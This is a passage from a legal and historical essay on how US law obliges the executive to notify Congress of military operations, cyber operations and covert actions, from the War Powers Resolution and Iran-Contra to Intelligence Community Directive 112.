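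Koh had precedents for reading "hostilities" narrowly. The Ford administration told Congress in 1975 that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. Justice Department lawyers later wrote that it need not cover sporadic attacks on American troops. Congress had also left the term undefined for nearly forty years.

Critics replied that if a standoff without a shot fired could count as hostilities, as the House committee had written, months of air strikes surely did. They also objected that two of the four limits, exposure and escalation, depend heavily on how well the other side can fight back, so a president could bomb a weak country indefinitely without asking Congress. Lawyers at the Pentagon and in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had thought the clock applied, but Obama overruled them. The critics seem to have had the better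 argument on the text and its history, but no court was willing to hear it, and they lacked a majority in Congress able to enforce it.

In Libya, a narrow definition of "hostilities" let the president avoid the War Powers Resolution's time limit, but Congress still received the information, partly by luck. The Resolution uses the same word to decide when the president must report and when he must stop, so a definition his lawyers adopt to escape the time limit can also excuse him from giving notice.

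### The boat strikes and the Iran war

The second Trump administration took the Libya argument further. On September 4, 2025, it informed Congress that it had struck an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean two days earlier. More strikes followed and killed dozens of people. As the 60 days ran out in early November, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would not seek Congress's approval or an extension, the Daily Herald reported. According to Truthout's *Top DOJ Lawyer Claims Trump Doesn't Need Congressional Approval for Boat Strikes*, his reason was that the strikes did not put American troops in harm's way. The Cipher Brief's *Trump's Latest Military Campaign Tests the Limits of Presidential War Powers* traces this reading to Libya. Koh had relied on four limits, but the new argument rested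 mainly on one, the troops' exposure to danger.

On this reading, some lethal operations need no report. A strike on a boat in international waters does not take forces into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, so the second trigger would probably not apply either. KVIA reported that several Democratic lawmakers and at least one Republican were already complaining that the administration had told them too little about its legal justification.

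The administration divided the war with Iran into parts instead of denying that it was a war. American attacks began on February 28, 2026, and President Donald Trump notified Congress on March 2, which set a 60-day deadline of May 1. On that day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7, after 38 days. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects this argument and holds that the war already violated the 60-day limit. Fighting resumed on July 7, and the president sent a new notice, which his administration saw as opening a new 60-day window (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*).

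Ronald Reagan had used this method in 1987 and 1988, when he reported six clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf over nearly ten months. In each of the last three reports, he declared the incident closed. Treating every clash as a separate event gave him a new 60-day clock each time. Bridgeman doubts that Congress can follow a clock that the executive can stop and restart, especially when the reports do not mention that it has done so.

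The notices did not enable Congress to stop the war. In June 2026 both chambers adopted a resolution against it, by 50 to 48 in the Senate, but ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) called the measure symbolic. Senate Republicans reversed course within days, after the president berated them. On September 24 the Senate rejected another resolution by 50 to 49, according to Reuters' *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). The war continued in late November, 140 days after the fighting resumed. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, Anderson (2026) expected the presidential veto to remain an obstacle even after the Democrats' large midterm victory.

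Congress has written separate rules for operations that legislators might not otherwise learn about, such as an unannounced raid or an intrusion into a foreign network. Legislators would have known about a war with Iran even without a letter.

### Notices of sensitive operations

These rules are in Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. They require the secretary of defense to inform the congressional defense committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

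| Section of Title 10 | What the committees must hear about | When |
|---|---|---|
| 130f | Sensitive military operations | In writing within 48 hours |
| 395 | Sensitive military cyber operations | In writing within 48 hours |
| 396 | Use of an approved cyber weapon | In writing within 48 hours |
| 396 | Legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
| 484 | All offensive and "significant" defensive cyber operations | Briefing every quarter |

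If somebody leaks a sensitive operation or a cyber weapon, the secretary must tell the committees immediately, "to the maximum extent practicable".

Section 130f covers lethal or capture operations that target specific individuals, whether American forces carry them out or a foreign partner does so in coordination with them. It also covers operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners, and operations to free someone from hostile foreign forces. The original text, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional notification of sensitive military operations*, required notice "promptly" but set no number of hours, so a secretary could have argued that notice after three weeks was prompt. Congress inserted "no later than 48 hours" in 2016.

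Congress also had to rewrite the definition in 2018. The earlier version applied to operations outside "a declared theater of active armed conflict", so officials first had to decide where the theater ended.

The definition in section 395 is harder to apply. A sensitive military cyber operation is one that the armed forces intend to have cyber effects on a foreign country or terrorist organization. The United States must not be engaged in hostilities with the target, or must not have publicly acknowledged that it is. The operation must also have a "medium to high degree of impact" on its objective, in the Congressional Research Service's description. So if Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, plans to disable a militia's servers and its staff rate the likely impact as low, the section does not require notice to the committees within 48 hours. The section also excludes covert actions,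 which need a presidential finding, and training exercises to which every affected country has consented, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §395*.

Officials who deny that the country is in "hostilities" avoid a duty under the War Powers Resolution, but the same denial can create one under section 395. An administration that told Congress in May 2026 that hostilities with Iran had ended could hardly have argued in the same month that a cyber operation against Iran needed no notice because the two countries were fighting. These opposite effects make a narrow reading of the contested term less attractive, though there is no sign that Congress planned this.

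The quarterly briefings are a check on the 48-hour notices. They must cover every offensive cyber operation of the previous three months, including clandestine ones, and identify the command involved and the legal authority for each. If staff rated an offensive operation as low-impact and no notice was sent, the committees should still learn of it at the next briefing, where members can ask why they weren't notified earlier. The check is weaker for defensive operations, because the briefings need to cover only the "significant" ones.

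Outsiders can say little about how well the Pentagon complies, because these notices go to four committees and not to the public, so nobody can compile them as Bridgeman's team compiled the War Powers reports. A 2009 House report on that year's intelligence bill, written before these sections existed, describes a problem that may affect compliance. It objected to the Pentagon's use of the label "operational preparation of the environment", which means work in places where the military might later have to fight. The report accused the department of applying the label where there was only "the slightest nexus" to some distant, theoretical operation. Activities with that label often escaped the intelligence committees' oversight, and the defense committees could not be expected to supervise intelligence work outside their jurisdiction.

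Legal classification also determined how Congress learned of secret cyber operations. In 2018 Congress declared that clandestine military cyber operations are traditional military activities, which puts them outside the rules for covert action. The legislators who negotiated the law complained that the executive had "squandered years" debating the question, and wanted the Pentagon to have more freedom to act. Congress thus gave up a presidential finding for many such operations and relied on notice after the event and quarterly briefings. The intelligence committees receive neither, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether they are told enough.

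### What a fixed deadline gives Congress

A fixed deadline makes it possible to prove a failure to report on time. Bridgeman's researchers could see from the dates that a few War Powers reports had apparently arrived late. They could also show that the Reagan administration reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but did not report shooting down Libyan jets in 1981 or 1989. Nobody could have compiled a similar record for the Atomic Energy Commission's standing duty, because it set no deadline for reporting a loss such as the missing uranium at Argonne.

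The reports also form a public record covering every president since Ford. Researchers have used it to trace how the claimed grounds for using force have widened, which probably matters more over time than any single report.

When a law lists the events that require notice, officials don't have to guess what Congress would find interesting. The House committee wanted reports on combat-equipped deployments that carried "some risk, however small" of fighting. Presidents have therefore reported many operations that few legislators would have minded not hearing about, including 33 evacuations and missions to protect American citizens or property. A few of those could have gone badly wrong, and if they had, Congress would have known that the troops were there. Presidents have mostly filed these reports without resistance, and from Nixon onwards they have disputed other parts of the Resolution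 but not the duty to report.

### Why officials read triggers narrowly

When a trigger places a burden on the executive, the executive has a reason to decide that the trigger has not occurred. The War Powers Resolution is unusually good evidence for this, because the same officials apply three triggers in the same law and only one, "hostilities", carries a time limit. For fifty years, government lawyers have defined "hostilities" to exclude sporadic attacks, intermittent fighting, air campaigns against weak opponents and strikes on boats. The terms "combat-equipped" and "substantially enlarge" are just as vague but have caused much less argument.

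The 60-day limit burdens a president who admits that he has taken the country into hostilities, even if he does so promptly and honestly, whereas the penalty in Lupia and McCubbins's model is for lying.

Officials accepted the waiting periods for atomic agreements because the agreements could not take effect otherwise. A bombing takes effect whether or not the president has reported it. A legislature can therefore probably attach a heavy consequence to giving notice when the executive's action is invalid without it, but doing so carries a serious risk when the executive can act anyway.

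One remedy is to attach the time limit to something other than the notice, so that the notice itself has no consequences. Notices under sections 130f and 395 come close to having none, since they do not start a time limit. Bridgeman proposes milder changes to the Resolution that would require the president to name the trigger for each report and to send further reports during the 60-day period.

Even without the time limit, officials who would rather avoid questions from Congress would have a motive to read the reporting requirement narrowly, because every notice invites questions. In the 1980s, the executive filed no reports on American advisers in Central America because they kept away from areas where fighting was likely and did not count as "combat-equipped", even though reports under the "combat-equipped" trigger do not start the time limit. Later administrations did not report refueling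 Saudi aircraft during the war in Yemen.

The drafters of the 1973 triggers also did not foresee cyber operations. The triggers depend on "introducing" forces into a place, which an operation run remotely from Maryland does not obviously do. Bridgeman found no known 48-hour War Powers report on a hostile cyber operation through 2019. Congress had to write new triggers for cyber operations, which it could do only after learning of these operations by other means.

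## Covert action notices and the intelligence committees, 1974–1991

In 1974, a year after the War Powers Resolution, Congress began to require reports on covert action, operations intended to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. Congress first required an event-triggered notice, then added a standing duty in 1980, and rewrote both in 1991 after two serious failures. All three laws let the president report some operations "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the executive branch argued over that phrase for years.

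| | Hughes-Ryan Amendment, 1974 | Intelligence Oversight Act, 1980 | Intelligence Authorization Act, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty holder | President | CIA director and agency heads; president if notice is late | President, and agency heads |
| Recipients | Up to eight committees | The two intelligence committees | The two intelligence committees |
| Subject | CIA covert operations | All intelligence activities | All intelligence activities, with covert action defined |
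| When Congress must hear of a covert action | "In a timely fashion" | Beforehand or, failing that, "in a timely fashion" | Beforehand or, failing that, "in a timely fashion" |
| Use of the Gang of Eight | Not provided for | Any significant anticipated activity | Covert action only |

### From eight committees to two

The Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred spending on a CIA covert operation unless the president approved it in a finding and reported it to Congress in a timely way. Officials could not lawfully pay for an operation that the president never reported, so the notice had some of the force of the waiting periods for atomic agreements. But a report could count as timely even after the operation had begun. *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980), the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill that replaced this rule, records that President Jimmy Carter's CIA director, Stansfield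 Turner, wanted to keep the "timely" standard while telling far fewer committees.

Hughes-Ryan did not cover intelligence collection, failures or illegal acts. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that an executive order Carter signed in 1978 committed the executive branch to keep both intelligence committees fully and currently informed and to give them prior notice of covert action.

The 1980 Act put this practice into law. Congress borrowed the main phrase from the atomic energy legislation and applied it to "all intelligence activities". It also required officials to report illegal activities and significant intelligence failures, and to report significant anticipated activities before they started. These included every CIA covert operation.

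The Senate Intelligence Committee explained these terms. Other anticipated activities were significant if they had policy implications, for instance because they were very expensive or could damage relations with another country. The "day-to-day implementation" of an existing program was not significant. Failures included major errors of prediction, breakdowns in collection systems and leaks about sensitive sources. Agencies had to report an illegal activity once they had confirmed it, so slow confirmation could delay the report.

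The committee wrote that agency heads' "affirmative" duty to volunteer information covered "all major policies, directives, and intelligence activities". By including the word "major", the committee limited the duty to significant matters, a limit that the duty's text did not contain. To illustrate the rare cases in which officials might withhold sensitive details, the committee described an ally with a spy in the cabinet of an imaginary country, Ruritania. If the ally insisted that only the president and the CIA director learn the spy's identity, the committee would not ask for it. But if the spy's information proved to be fabricated and harmed the United States, the committee would have every right to find out.

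The president had two ways to avoid telling the full committees about a covert action in advance. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests, he could limit prior notice to the Gang of Eight, an arrangement that Senator Daniel Inouye proposed. Section 501(b) also provided for operations that he had not reported to anyone in Congress beforehand, requiring him to inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he had waited. Former CIA director William Colby said such a delay might be necessary if a cable arrived in the middle of the night offering an important opportunity and the reply had to go out within three hours. Otherwise, the committee expected officials to arrange notice "forthwith, without delay" when the president signed a finding.

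The Senate passed the bill 89 to 1. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (2019) report in *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* that the one opponent, William Proxmire, thought the reporting provision contained a loophole that "really ends any kind of effective reporting requirement".

### The harbor mining

In the early 1980s the CIA supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) says that in 1983 its members came to believe the program had grown beyond what they had originally understood it to be. They took the unusual step of refusing more money until the president set out his aims in a new finding. CIA director William Casey brought them a draft in August, which they told him was too broad, and he returned in September with a revised finding signed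 by President Ronald Reagan. The committee then approved the money almost unanimously. For a few months the members had real influence over a secret program because the CIA needed them to approve its funding.

The CIA then mined Nicaragua's harbors without giving the Senate committee proper notice. According to a CIA bulletin, officials first briefed the House committee on January 31, 1984, and the Senate committee on March 8. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's vice chairman, said the March 8 briefing was one "singularly obscure" sentence in a two-hour meeting. Officials repeated much the same sentence on March 13. The Senate committee concluded that it had learned of the operation only after the CIA had largely carried it out.

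Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, was defending a request for another $21 million for the program. He wrote to Casey that he had denied the mining because he had never heard of it, and had found out the next day that the president had approved it in writing in February. "This is no way to run a railroad," he wrote. On April 10 the Senate voted 84 to 12 for a resolution against funding the mining. Two days later Casey assured his staff that the CIA had complied with the letter and the spirit of the law. Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman, but stayed after Casey apologized to the committee on April 26 and agreed that it had not been adequately informed.

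Not every member accepted Goldwater's account. Senator Jake Garn did not think Casey had failed to notify the committee. Senator Patrick Leahy said senators should have known about the mining when they voted on the money, according to *Latin Debate Refocused*, a press report from that April.

The quarrel stemmed from an ambiguity in the 1980 Act, which made each covert operation a significant anticipated activity but did not specify when a new step within an approved operation became significant in its own right. The CIA could treat the mining as a way of carrying out the September finding. The committee had made this reading easier in 1980 by excluding day-to-day implementation, although laying mines in another country's harbors was not routine.

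Casey and the committee's leaders signed an agreement on June 6, 1984, to settle the point. It required prior notice of a new activity within an existing program if the activity was inherently significant. Signs of significance included:

- political sensitivity or potential for adverse consequences;
- a change in the program's scope;
- the involvement of American personnel; and
- approval by the president, or by anyone more senior than the officials who approved routine steps.

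The committee could also tell the CIA which other activities it wanted to hear about in advance. The agreement specified what written material the CIA had to supply with each finding and what its briefings had to cover. Officials would brief the committee annually on every continuing covert action. Casey later agreed to specific time limits when delays created a risk that activities would begin before the committee was notified.

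The standing duty failed in this case because the law let officials decide how much to tell the committee and in what form. A list of triggers would have worked better only if the mining had fitted one of them. A drafter in 1980 would probably not have thought of harbor mines, but could have listed presidential approval of a new kind of attack. That trigger would have applied in February, and the approval would have been evidence that a notice was due. Even then, officials could have met a bare duty to "notify" with one obscure sentence, so the agreement's rules on content were probably as valuable as its list.

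The standing duty still gave Goldwater and Moynihan a legal basis for their complaint. If the law had instead listed the events that required notice, and the mining was not among them, Casey could have told them that he had no obligation to mention it. The same law covered both committees, so its wording cannot explain why the House committee heard about the mining five weeks earlier. The House had already voted to end the Nicaraguan program, so its committee may have been asking harder questions.

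Congress responded to the episode by suspending money for the CIA's program in October 1984. The Senate committee thought poor supervision and management had certainly contributed to the suspension. The committee was soon surprised again when the press revealed that the CIA had produced a manual for the Contras with passages that readers could take as advice to assassinate people. An executive order prohibited assassination, but the committee had not learned of the manual through the duty to report illegal activities.

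### The Iran finding

In June 1986 Casey and the Senate committee's leaders reviewed their agreement, concluded that it was working well, and updated it to cover any "substantial nonroutine support". Reagan had signed a finding on secret missile transfers to Iran on January 17 of that year (Congressional Research Service, 2006), but the senators did not know that it existed.

The administration was selling arms to Iran partly to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon. According to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, the CIA flew a shipment of arms to Iran in November 1985 with no finding to authorize it. Casey's deputy, John McMahon, discovered this within days and ordered a finding, which could only justify the flight retroactively. Reagan reportedly signed it in haste, and two more versions followed in January. Reagan and Casey ordered officials not to tell Congress about the operation,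 although the law would have let them limit prior notice to eight people.

The arms sales to Iran became public in November 1986. Congress had gone without notice for about ten months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*. Officials had also diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, and no finding covered the diversion.

On December 17, 1986, after the story broke, Charles Cooper of the Justice Department wrote a legal defense of the delay. The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986) proceeds in four steps:

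1. The Constitution gives the president broad power over foreign affairs. Secret diplomacy and intelligence are at the center of this power, and it includes protecting Americans abroad. Cooper relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the government in international relations.
2. Officials should read statutes so as to avoid constitutional conflicts, which means resolving any ambiguity in favor of the president's discretion.
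3. Section 501(b) accepts that the president will sometimes withhold prior notice. Disclosure halfway through an operation can ruin it as easily as disclosure beforehand, so permission to withhold notice would be meaningless if it expired while the operation was still under way.
4. "Timely" therefore means as soon as the president judges that telling the committees will not interfere with success. Several related operations may count as a single undertaking for this purpose.

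The result, in Cooper's words, was "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress. On this reading, the hope of freeing hostages could justify silence for as long as negotiations lasted.

Cooper's third step is his best, because some operations do last longer than any deadline and people can die if word gets out. But the opinion is a weak account of what Congress meant in 1980. The Senate committee had written that the clause deferring to the president's constitutional authority applied to the general duty but expressly not to section 501(b). The bill's sponsor, Senator Walter Huddleston, told the Senate that a president might cite that authority for withholding prior notice but could not make the same claim about timely notice. The committee also wanted the president's reasons so that it could judge whether they were valid and whether it should change the law. It could hardly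 do that while an operation remained hidden for most of a year. Cooper acknowledged that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not tried to analyze both sides fully.

In a footnote, he called "fully and currently informed" the more precise of the two phrases, because the Senate committee had explained that it meant notice "without delay". The standing duty therefore had a clearer deadline than the provision written specifically for late notices. Section 501(b) had a definite trigger, but its deadline depended entirely on the president's judgment, which illustrates Kaplow's point that a list can work like a standard.

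A fixed deadline would have worked better than the requirement of "timely" notice for the January finding. Under a rule requiring notice within 48 hours of the president's signature, withholding notice would have been unlawful from January 19, 1986, at least on the face of the statute. The rule might not have changed the minds of Casey and the president, but it would have deprived them of an argument and given officials like McMahon, who had already insisted on a finding, a specific deadline to cite.

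The same rule would not have covered the flight in November 1985 or the diversion of money to the Contras, because nobody had signed a finding that could trigger the deadline for notice. The standing duty did cover them, since it applied to all intelligence activities, with or without a signed finding. That duty failed because the people required to report the activities were determined not to.

### The fight over a 48-hour limit

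Congress's Iran-Contra committee blamed people more than laws for the affair, which its majority attributed to "the failure of individuals to observe the law" (quoted in Conner, *Intelligence Oversight*). The committee still recommended a firm deadline for late notices. Two nominees for CIA director, Robert Gates and William Webster, also told senators that "timely" notice should mean within a few days, and Gates hinted that he might resign if a president ordered him to wait longer.

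Reagan tried to settle the matter without legislation. In August 1987 he promised that findings would be in writing and would not authorize anything retroactively. He also promised to notify Congress within two working days of an operation's start "in all but the most exceptional circumstances". A later version of the policy required officials to reconsider any longer delay at least every ten days. But a president can revise or revoke such a directive without asking Congress.

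Senator William Cohen, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 1987 to write the 48-hour notice limit into law, and members of the House committee had a similar bill. The Senate passed Cohen's bill in March 1988, but the House never voted on its version. Accounts differ on whether the Senate's 48 hours would have run from the signing of a finding or from the start of the operation. Only a limit that ran from the start of the operation could have covered the November 1985 shipment, for which no finding had been signed.

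The administration's best argument was that no single deadline suits every operation. William Barr, who succeeded Cooper, made a more moderate version of this argument in a draft letter to Cohen in 1989. He wrote that a president could delay notice in exceptional circumstances, such as when disclosure might endanger American lives, but had to inform Congress once the need for secrecy had passed. His position was supported by the Carter administration's operation to get six Americans out of Iran after the revolution. Congress was not told at first, and a leak might have killed them. Cooper argued more broadly that Congress makes laws and does not administer operations, so it did not need to know about every finding within two days.

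Cohen replied at the 1987 hearings by asking how Congress could know that a president was using his exclusive powers properly if nobody told it he was using them. McMahon, by then retired, supported applying the 48-hour rule in all circumstances. He said the committee had to be a partner in intelligence work, particularly since it controlled the money.

Cohen had the stronger case. Existing law already let the president limit advance notice to eight people, so the added risk of a leak was small, and the operation that prompted the dispute had lasted for months. Barr's test was sensible in principle, but the president would apply it himself, in secret, to an operation he had approved. Still, a president who believed the Constitution entitled him to keep silent would probably do so under any statute. A deadline could make him acknowledge that he was relying on the Constitution, but only once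 he told Congress something. One compromise draft, held by the National Security Archive, a research institute, set a 48-hour limit but allowed later notice if the president stated the constitutional basis for the delay.

In April 1989 Cohen offered to drop the 48-hour limit if the new administration of George H.W. Bush accepted that "timely" meant within a few days and withdrew Cooper's opinion. Otherwise he would try to stop the CIA from using its reserve fund for covert actions without the committees' prior approval. This threat revived the method of Hughes-Ryan, which had made funding conditional on a report. The Senate committee voted unanimously in July to restrict the fund. Barr replied that Congress could not make a president give up a constitutional power in return for funding, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney advised Bush to threaten a veto.

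Bush and the senators reached a deal in October. Cumming quotes a letter in which Bush said he expected to give notice "within a few days" when he had not given it in advance, and would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority. In return, the Senate committee dropped the 48-hour requirement from its bill.

### The veto and the 1991 settlement

On November 30, 1990, Bush vetoed the 1991 intelligence bill by withholding his signature. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi attribute the veto to Cheney's advice about notice, but Bush's memorandum of disapproval gives a different main reason (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The bill would have counted any American "request" to a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action as a covert action itself. Congress had reason to want such a rule because officials had solicited money for the Contras from Saudi Arabia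 and other countries. Bush objected that diplomats could not tell which conversations would count as requests and might avoid sensitive discussions altogether.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) records that the chairmen of both committees had assured Bush the day before that preliminary contacts would not require a finding. The administration had also told Congress earlier that he would sign. But his complaint about the wording had some merit, because a vague trigger can discourage lawful conduct as well as give officials room to avoid reporting.

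Bush's second objection was that the legislators' explanation of the bill interpreted "timely" notice as notice "within a few days", without exception. He thought this undercut his agreement with the committees. So both sides were willing to use the phrase "a few days" as long as they did not have to agree on whether the law required it.

Congress removed the "request" clause and changed the explanation, and Bush signed a new bill on August 14, 1991. The statute still sets no limit in days for late notice to Congress. In their report, the negotiators kept "within a few days" but conceded that they could not prevent a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer. In a signing statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), Bush said that the provision made no substantive change to existing law. If another president withheld a finding for ten months,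 Congress would have better evidence that he had broken the law than it had in 1986, but he could still make Cooper's argument.

Other parts of the 1991 Act dealt more firmly with what had gone wrong. Section 501, in the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2021), puts the main duty to inform the committees on the president, who must also ensure that they hear "promptly" of illegal activities. This made sense because the National Security Council staff had run much of the Iran operation, and the president was the one official responsible for both that staff and the CIA. The section also says that officials cannot use the chapter to justify withholding information on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

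Section 502 continues agency heads' standing duty to inform the committees about all intelligence activities except covert action, expressly including significant anticipated activities and significant failures. The current text, in the U.S. Code under *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, no longer includes the 1980 clause that made the duty depend on the president's constitutional authority.

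Section 503 defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to keep its role hidden. The definition excludes intelligence collection and traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activities, so an official can avoid the need for a finding by putting an operation in one of those categories. Each finding must be in writing and must identify the agencies involved and any plan to use third parties. It cannot authorize past actions, which rules out the kind of finding that McMahon had ordered. If there is no time to write a finding first, officials must complete one within 48 hours. Congress thus obtained a fixed deadline for writing a finding, but not for sending it to the committees.

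The section now also requires the president to report significant changes to an approved covert action and developments such as a serious risk to life or diplomatic relations. These triggers resemble those Casey accepted after the harbor mining.

During the same years, the Senate Intelligence Committee began reviewing every covert action each quarter and created its own audit staff, which made it less dependent on what the CIA told it. A quarterly review could not have revealed the Iran operation to senators who did not know of the finding, but auditors with access to the CIA's financial records would have had some chance of noticing it.

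Congress also narrowed the use of the Gang of Eight in 1991, allowing presidents to limit notice to the group only for covert actions. The negotiators intended this exception for operations so sensitive or dangerous that as few people as possible should know about them. After 2001, officials gave similarly restricted briefings on intelligence collection, which the 1991 rule did not cover.

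## Lists that define what the open duty covers

American intelligence agencies' standing duty to inform the intelligence committees depends heavily on the word "significant", which the statute does not define. Thousands of employees cannot each work out what the word means, so the agencies have written lists of what counts. The duty is still formally open, but in practice it has come to resemble a set of event-triggered notices for events the agencies choose.

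### How the CIA came to write a list

In April 1995 a CIA task force asked the agency's offices how they kept Congress informed. Most offices in the director's own area had no contact with Congress, or had it only when the congressional affairs office asked them for something, according to the CIA's *Congress and DCI Area Responsibilities* (1995). The Directorate of Administration, which handled matters such as buildings and personnel, replied that statutes or regulations required all its reporting. For example, it had to notify the committees two weeks before signing a lease on more than 20,000 square feet and 30 days before setting up a new guard post.

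The CIA had no comparable rule for informants who might be murderers. The *Report on the Guatemala Review* (1996), by the Intelligence Oversight Board, a panel that advised the president, found credible allegations that several CIA informants in Guatemala had ordered, planned or taken part in crimes such as assassination and torture since 1984. The agency knew of many of these allegations at the time but did not properly inform Congress. The board concluded that the CIA's leaders had violated the standing duty. It thought the duty was too broad for anyone to fulfill to the letter, but believed officers had withheld information they owed Congress on even the narrowest reading.

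The board found no intent to mislead, although officials had deliberately withheld some information, largely to protect sources. It mainly blamed the lack of any systematic process for notifying Congress and too little emphasis on notification from the CIA's leaders, going back to 1980. The CIA's scheduled reports did not make up for the missing notices. Twice a year it reported to Congress on its efforts to improve respect for human rights in Guatemala, but these reports were misleading because they covered only its positive contributions.

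CIA director John Deutch had already drawn a similar conclusion in *Congressional Notification* (1996), a memorandum to all employees. He wrote that staff clearly understood the general requirement but had not adequately understood which specific events to report. He announced that each directorate now had an officer accountable for reporting and that a regulation would follow.

The CIA's regulation *Reporting of Intelligence Activities to Congress* took effect in March 1996. Heads of offices had to refer any activity that might fall under its guidelines to the agency's lawyers or its congressional affairs office. The lawyers decided whether the law required a report, and the congressional office could add other matters for policy reasons. Managers were also expected to refer anything "extraordinarily sensitive, unprecedented, or highly unusual", which could include events that nobody had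 listed. Under the regulation, the guidelines were not a comprehensive list of what to report, but they were the "sole authoritative guidance" on what might count as a significant activity or failure. The lawyers' view of the director's legal duty was conclusive.

### What later lists added

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had its own criteria. Its staff article *Keeping Congress Informed* (2004) listed six signs that a proposed activity might be significant and eight signs of a significant failure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all the intelligence agencies, issued common guidance, *Reporting of Intelligence Activities to Congress*, in January 2006 under a 2005 serial number. In November 2011 it replaced this guidance with Intelligence Community Directive 112, *Congressional Notification*, which it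 later revised.

| | NSA article, 2004 | Common guidance, 2006 | Directive 112, 2011 | Directive 112, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None given | "Timely" | 14 days after the decision to report | 14 days after the decision to report |
| New collection techniques | Not listed | "Dramatic" departures | "Significant" departures | "Significant" departures |
| Suspected violations of law | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
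| Risk of appearing in the media | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Effects on Americans' privacy | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Significant legal interpretations | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Within 30 days |
| Instruction for doubtful cases | None | None | Notify | Notify |

The NSA's list was narrower than the later ones but more specific in places. It covered, for example, false information from a foreign partner that had helped justify an activity already reported to the committees. An agency that has seen a particular kind of failure can describe it better than an office writing for all sixteen agencies. The common guidance let agencies keep more detailed rules as long as those rules were consistent with it.

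Much of what the 2011 directive added came out of a dispute in 2009. That March, the director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, told the agencies to report significant activities within 14 days. In June, CIA director Leon Panetta told the House committee about a secret program the agency had begun in 2001 and never reported. Blair ordered a review of every agency's procedures, and in October he "strongly encouraged" the agencies to compare them with a set of best practices, such as having a single person responsible for notices. The transcript of a hearing that month, in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Congressional Notification* (2009), shows that legislators thought encouragement was too weak. The committee finished its investigation in November 2010 and asked for a plan to carry out its recommendations within 30 days. A year later, Directive 112 made several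 of Blair's suggestions mandatory.

The rule on legal interpretations probably has a similar origin. The revised directive says that it reflects congressional direction, and a 2009 House bill would have required extensive disclosure of legal advice within the executive branch. Robert Litt, ODNI's general counsel, told the October hearing that such a requirement would intrude on the president's prerogatives. ODNI later adopted a narrower rule, under which an agency must summarize the interpretation but need not hand over the advice itself.

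### Directive 112 step by step

The revised directive, ODNI's *Congressional Notification*, does not cover covert action, reports by inspectors general or routine briefings. For everything else, the head of each agency decides whether an event is reportable, must reassess that decision as facts change, and may consider what the committees have already heard. The directive presumes that notice will be in writing but states that not every intelligence activity warrants written notice.

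It then names seven kinds of significant anticipated activity:

- activities with a foreseeable and significant risk of "exposure, compromise, and loss of human life";
- activities likely to have a major impact on important foreign policy or security interests;
- transfers of arms, services or controlled equipment worth more than $1 million to a recipient outside the agency;
- extensive reorganizations;
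- new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier operations or respond to significant foreign developments;
- significant activities that the president or the National Security Council has specifically directed; and
- significant purchases or budget changes that would concern Congress and that other rules do not cover.

The four kinds of significant failure are:

- a loss of classified information so large or prolonged that it suggests a systemic problem;
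- a significant leak that may put national security at substantial risk;
- a potentially pervasive failure or compromise of a collection system; and
- a finding that foreign deception or major errors had shaped an intelligence product, with a significant impact on American policy.

Only one of these eleven items, the $1 million transfer, has a threshold that an outsider could check. The other ten replace the statute's word "significant" with narrower tests such as "extensive", "major" or "substantial". They still help, because an official can more easily decide whether a reorganization is extensive than whether anything in the agency is significant. But Litt doubted that anyone could remove judgment altogether. He pointed out that a significant sum for the office that runs spy satellites differs from a significant sum for the State Department's small intelligence branch.

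Read literally, the first item requires a risk to life as well as a risk of exposure, so it would not cover an operation that could cause only a scandal. The second item might cover such an operation if the scandal were likely to have a major impact on foreign policy.

As a matter of policy, the directive adds ten more kinds of events, including major cost overruns, deaths during an operation, suspected violations of law, serious misconduct and activities likely to significantly affect Americans' privacy. The criteria are "not exhaustive", and an agency may not decide against notifying the committees solely because an event meets none of them. When in doubt, an agency should notify the committees. Each notice must describe the role of every agency involved, in addition to the facts and explanation that the statute already requires. The Senate committee would have learned more about the harbor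 mining from such a notice than it did from one obscure sentence.

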